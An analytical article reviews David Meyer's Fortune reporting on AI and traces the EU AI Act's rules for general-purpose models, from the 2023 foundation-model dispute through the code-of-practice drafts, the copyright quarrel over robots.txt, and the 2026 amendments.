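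Meyer's sympathies show most clearly on copyright. Six of the 50 AI headlines since late February 2023 are about artists, authors, musicians or publishers and the use of their work. The first is "First, A.I. came for the artists—here's why that was a mistake" and the last is from his final Fortune article, on the EU's AI law. In the July 2024 newsletter about Apple's board seat, he also summarised a story about a design tool that kept producing copies of Apple's weather app. The tool's maker denied heavily training it on existing apps. Meyer called the copying another case of an AI seeming to regurgitate material "that someone else spent time and effort creating".

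### Extinction and loss of control

There is very little sign that Meyer wrote about AI causing human extinction or escaping human control. None of the 165 headlines in the table's 11 pages is about either. The closest is a January 2025 report on researchers who tricked DeepSeek into giving bomb-making instructions, which is about people misusing AI.

He may still have written about the subject, because the six pages from 21 February 2023 onwards hold only 90 headlines, about a quarter of what he published in that time. If he had written ten such pieces, scattered at random, there would be about a one in 20 chance that none of them appeared among the 90. For two pieces, the chance would be better than even. He may also have discussed the idea under a headline about something else. But it was clearly not one of his regular themes, even though many AI researchers and company heads were talking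 about it in public during those two years.

Fortune's division of labour may be part of the reason. Jeremy Kahn wrote Eye on AI, its AI newsletter, and had just published a book on AI when Meyer recommended it to Data Sheet readers in July 2024. The big questions about where AI was heading would naturally have gone to Kahn. Meyer had also spent years covering privacy complaints and antitrust cases. A reporter with that background will tend to ask what a company did, which rule applies and who enforces it, and those questions are hard to apply to extinction.

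### Leaving Fortune

Meyer lost or gave up Data Sheet before he left the magazine. He was already splitting his time in late 2024. Of the 15 pieces Fortune lists for him in the two months to mid-January 2025, seven were newsletter items and seven were news reports. By March 2025 Andrew Nusca, who had announced Data Sheet's launch more than ten years earlier, was signing every weekday edition. The newsletter has since become Fortune Tech, according to Fortune's *Data Sheet*.

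Meyer's own articles stopped at the end of March 2025. Fortune gives neither a date nor a reason for his departure, and he doesn't seem to have explained it publicly. His only known later work is the podcast *Tech Gets Real*.

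## Reporting on the EU AI Act, 2023 to 2025

In his last week writing for Fortune, Meyer published two articles about how companies would have to comply with the EU's AI Act. He had covered the law since at least November 2023, when its negotiators were still arguing over whether it should apply to AI models.

The Act mostly regulates what people use AI for. It bans a few uses, such as scoring people on their social behaviour or inferring workers' emotions. Uses in areas like recruitment, visa decisions and policing can count as high-risk. Companies that supply high-risk systems must document them, make them accurate and secure, and ensure that a person oversees them. Most other uses carry light duties or none.

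General-purpose models fit badly into this scheme, because the company that makes one can't know everything its customers will build with it. The Act therefore adds duties for the providers of these models. *Article 53* requires them to keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on a model what it can and can't do, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of the most capable models have further duties under Article 55.

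### Foundation models and the political deal

The duties for models almost didn't make it into the law. In *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, Meyer (2023) reported on 27 November that Germany, France and Italy had unexpectedly come out against regulating "foundation models", then the usual term for models such as GPT-4. The three governments wanted providers to regulate themselves, with stricter rules only for high-risk applications. In Meyer's example, the Act would have covered ChatGPT but not the GPT-4 model that powered it.

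Meyer doubted that the German and French governments were trying to help American companies. He pointed instead to Aleph Alpha, a German AI company with money from SAP and Bosch, and Mistral, a French AI company whose co-founder Cédric O had been Emmanuel Macron's digital minister until the previous year. His explanation is plausible, but he had no evidence from inside either government and didn't try to explain Italy's position.

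He quoted three people, none of whom defended the three governments. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued that even self-regulation would need minimum standards on transparency and cybersecurity, which Parliament wanted in the Act. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, objected to former ministers lobbying on their old portfolios. Benedikt Kohn, a lawyer, thought failure would be a bitter blow to the EU's hopes of leading on AI regulation. There was a decent case for the governments' position, since a model harms nobody until people use it, and rules on uses apply where the harm happens. But a small company building on GPT-4 can't inspect or retrain it as OpenAI can.

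Meyer called a compromise from the Commission "weak sauce" compared with what Parliament wanted. The compromise would have required providers of powerful "general-purpose AI models" to document them and accept official monitoring. He thought the talks would quite likely drag on into 2024, when European elections would get in the way, but the negotiators reached a deal within two weeks. The deal went further than the compromise he had described, requiring providers of the riskiest models to test them for dangerous behaviour. The law kept the Commission's new name for the models.

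On 11 December, Meyer (2023) reported the complaints in *A lot of people aren’t happy with Europe’s new AI Act*. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, wanted lawmakers to wait until they understood what they were regulating. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade body, predicted that AI companies and talent would leave Europe. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, complained that the law left virtual assistants "basically unregulated". EDRi, a digital rights group that also appeared in Meyer's 2015 article on privacy complaints, objected that the EU was legalising live facial recognition in public spaces for the first time, even if only for a few purposes such as finding suspects.

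Meyer didn't say whether he liked the deal, but he treated some of its critics more sceptically than others. He told readers that big technology companies fund Castro's organisation, and he countered the CCIA's criticism by citing Jeannette Gorzala, who represents European AI entrepreneurs and thought the provisions for smaller firms would help start-ups. He included no reply to BEUC or EDRi. The funding is relevant and Gorzala makes a useful point, but a police chief could have given an equally useful reply to EDRi.

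### The guide to the law

Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. That day, in *Here’s what’s in the EU AI Act, which just got approved*, Meyer (2024) described the law's contents, from the bans to the maximum fine of €35 million or 7 percent of global revenue, whichever is higher, and left out the politics. He quoted only the law's text. He didn't judge whether the Act balanced safety and innovation, and ended by asking readers what they thought.

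The guide is clear and mostly accurate, but it has one mistake that matters for the later copyright dispute. Meyer gave the impression that providers of fully open-source models, unless the models are extremely powerful, don't have to publish a training summary or show that they follow copyright law. Article 53 exempts these providers only from preparing technical documentation and informing companies that build on their models. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary.

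### The lawmakers' letter

The Act leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. Article 55, for instance, requires providers to look for systemic risks but doesn't list them. Independent experts drafted the code for the Commission's AI Office, taking comments from companies, researchers and campaigners. Signing is voluntary and gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply. Companies that don't sign must convince the Commission by some other means. So companies probably wouldn't test for a risk that the drafters left out of the code.

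Meyer (2025) reported on 26 March, in *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*, that people who had negotiated the Act thought the third draft left out too much. *Article 55* of the EU AI Act gives providers of models with systemic risk four main duties. They must evaluate the model, partly through adversarial testing (trying to get it to do harmful things), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure against hackers.

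The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Each operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers, and a computer doing a billion billion of them every second would need almost four months to reach that total. Fortune's page omits the exponent formatting and prints the threshold as "1025". Lawmakers used computing power as a stand-in for capability, which is much harder to measure. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, though Meyer mentioned only the panel.

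The experts' first draft, from November 2024, listed large-scale disinformation and discrimination among the systemic risks, according to A&O Shearman's *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI code of practice*. Five weeks later, the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* still required signatories to treat "large-scale, illegal discrimination" as a systemic risk, along with manipulation such as large-scale election interference.

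The change came on 11 March 2025, in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The compulsory list now had four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over AI. The drafters moved discrimination and threats to democratic processes to another list, of risks "for potential consideration", which providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future".

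Meyer compared the three drafts correctly but didn't mention that providers would still have had to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, meaning whether a model could push people into decisions that caused serious harm on a large scale. That covers some election interference, although the drafters had deleted elections from their examples. It probably doesn't cover a chatbot that misinforms voters by accident. Providers would no longer have had to assess the risk of biased decisions about job applicants or borrowers.

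In their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025) urged Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, to reject the code if necessary. They argued that providers have to assess risks to fundamental rights and to "the society as a whole" because the Act's definition of systemic risk names both. They thought the drafters had confused the test for whether a model comes under Article 55, which depends on its capabilities or reach, with the question of which dangers its provider must then examine. They also cited rulings of the EU's top court that only the legislature may set a law's essential rules, which would mean that a code can't narrow them.

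The drafters had an answer to the second point. The Act's definition first limits systemic risk to risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The lawmakers and Meyer both left this phrase out when they quoted the definition, but the drafters relied on it. They explained in the third draft that they had narrowed the list to such risks and that other laws, including the GDPR, were better suited to some of the rest. Even a crude program can discriminate against job applicants, for example, whereas giving real help with a biological weapon takes a very capable model.

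But when thousands of companies build on one biased model, they can spread its bias much further than any crude program would. The drafters had made this argument in the second draft. The lawmakers were therefore right that discrimination can be a systemic risk, and a code that lets companies ignore it is hard to reconcile with a law that names fundamental rights. Their claim that the law leaves no room to narrow the list was weaker. The drafters also noted, correctly, that gaps in the code don't release anyone from the duty to assess systemic risks, but a company that has done everything in the code has little reason to look further.

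Meyer interviewed Brando Benifei, the first signatory, who had been one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act. Benifei thought the political climate might have contributed to the weaker draft. He saw pressure from the United States, but considered it "very naive" to think that concessions would satisfy the Trump administration, "because it would never be enough". He and other former negotiators had met the AI Office that week, and after the meeting he was fairly optimistic that the drafters would reverse the changes.

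He offered no evidence that American pressure had altered the draft. The letter refers to "the current geopolitical situation" but doesn't mention Trump or the United States, so Fortune's headline presents one signatory's remarks as a warning from the whole group. Meyer did much the same in the article when he wrote that the lawmakers feared the Commission might be trying to curry favour with Trump. Benifei is the only signatory he quoted on this.

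Meyer's article first appeared without a fresh reply from the Commission or the drafters, and he added one from each the next day. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission would respond to the letter in due course and "reserves its position" until the final draft. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament and one of the drafters, acknowledged the letter's strong wording on the scope of the law and looked forward to more discussion with everyone involved. Neither reply defended the change. Schaake chaired the working group on governance, and Meyer quoted nobody from the group on risk assessment. He could have taken that group's reasons from the draft, which gives them directly under the compulsory list.

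Meyer gave by far the most space to the lawmakers' case. He quoted their letter at length and wrote in his own voice that the third draft was where the code "becomes problematic". He quoted no AI company, although he reported that the leading American ones had stepped up their lobbying.

The Financial Times reported on the letter first, as Meyer acknowledged, and *AI model providers see EU legislators raise ‘great concern’* (Bertuzzi, 2025) also covered it on 25 March. Fortune added the full text, which it said was previously unpublished. Readers could check the legal argument and its footnotes, which Meyer's article barely touches. They could also see that the eight signatories ranged from the centre-right to the Greens, and that one, Carme Artigas, had negotiated for the national governments. Voss also signed, 16 months after Meyer quoted him on foundation models.

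### Rights holders and robots.txt

Two days later, in his last Fortune article, *Publishers, journalists, and film producers attack ‘fundamentally flawed’ plan*, Meyer (2025) reported that a coalition of rights holders wanted the EU to overhaul or abandon the same draft. EU copyright law generally lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for analysis, unless the owner has reserved the right. Article 53 requires AI companies to identify and respect these reservations, "including through state-of-the-art technologies".

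The coalition complained that the draft treated robots.txt as the only inviolable way to reserve rights. Website operators use this file to tell crawlers, programs that automatically collect web pages, which parts of a site to avoid. The file can't force a crawler to comply, and Meyer called the method "venerable but frequently ignored". It also gives control to whoever runs the website, who often isn't the copyright owner. A novelist, for example, can't edit the robots.txt file of a shop that displays an extract from her book.

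The rights holders also objected that companies would no longer have to be open about how they handled requests not to use content. Meyer noted that companies would need to make only "reasonable efforts" to avoid piracy sites. The coalition concluded that "no code would be better". This position had some logic, because without a code each company would still have had to show the Commission how it met its duty under Article 53, whereas with a weak code it could point to the code instead.

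The European Commission viewed the copyright section more favorably. Its *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) described the section as simpler and clearer than before. The Commission told Meyer that the code was a compromise and that it would wait for the final draft. Here too, Meyer gives the complainants most of the space. The only person he interviewed at length, David Wong of Thomson Reuters, also wanted strong copyright protection. Thomson Reuters had recently won a copyright case against an AI company. No AI company explained why it might prefer robots.txt. One reason is that any crawler can read the file, whereas a reservation in a website's terms and conditions could be in any of the EU's 24 languages.

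Meyer was a journalist writing for a publisher about a dispute in which journalists and publishers were on one side. His facts come mostly from a public statement, so there is little reason to doubt them, but his interest in the outcome made it more important for him to give the AI companies' case.

### The final code and the amended Act

The experts delivered the final code on 10 July 2025, more than two months late, and the lawmakers got part of what they had asked for. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires companies that sign to list possible risks, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. They must draw on examples such as discrimination and harm to democratic processes, then decide which of the listed risks are systemic. The four compulsory risks are the same as in the third draft, though the drafters now mention that manipulation could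 undermine democratic processes.

A company must therefore now consider discrimination, but it can conclude that the risk isn't systemic. In deciding, it must ask whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, so the drafters kept the narrow reading that the lawmakers had attacked. Benifei accepted the result. He and Michael McNamara, co-leaders of Parliament's working group on the Act, called the code a "compromise that retains core protections", according to MLex's *Leading EU lawmakers give blessing to AI Act’s code of practice* (2025). In *AI Act* (2025), the industry group CCIA Europe still complained of a disproportionate burden.

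The drafters were worried about the computing threshold. They had written the chapter for about five to 15 providers, but estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 operations within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold or make it easier for companies to contest the presumption.

The rights holders lost more clearly. EPC's *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025), issued on 30 July, rejected the code, the Commission's guidelines and its template for training summaries, calling the package a "missed opportunity" that benefited only the AI companies. Rights holders can still argue that a company relying on robots.txt alone breaks Article 53, because the article's wording on state-of-the-art technologies is still in force.

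The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) explained that the AI Office would be able to enforce them one year later for new models and two years later for models already on the market.

By then the EU was also rewriting other parts of the Act. Parliament and the Council agreed on amendments on 7 May 2026, which came into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). In his guide, Meyer had expected the whole Act to apply by mid-2026, but the amendments postpone the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to Abreu Advogados' *AI OMNIBUS* (2026). They also give the AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

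The case for the delay is mainly practical. Taylor Wessing's *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cited late technical standards, unclear governance and higher compliance costs than expected. If the law demands an appropriate level of accuracy and nobody has published a standard for it, even a conscientious company has to guess. But the high-risk rules exist to protect people such as job and visa applicants, who will now wait at least 16 months longer for that protection while companies and governments keep using the systems. The delay also penalises companies that spent money to be ready on time.

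The amendments also added two bans. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or material depicting child sexual abuse, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. In CDT's *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025), civil society groups had accused the code's third draft of downgrading these risks, among others. The drafters had argued that other rules could deal with some risks better than the code. The EU eventually wrote such rules for these two risks, but they took effect more than 20 months after the third draft.
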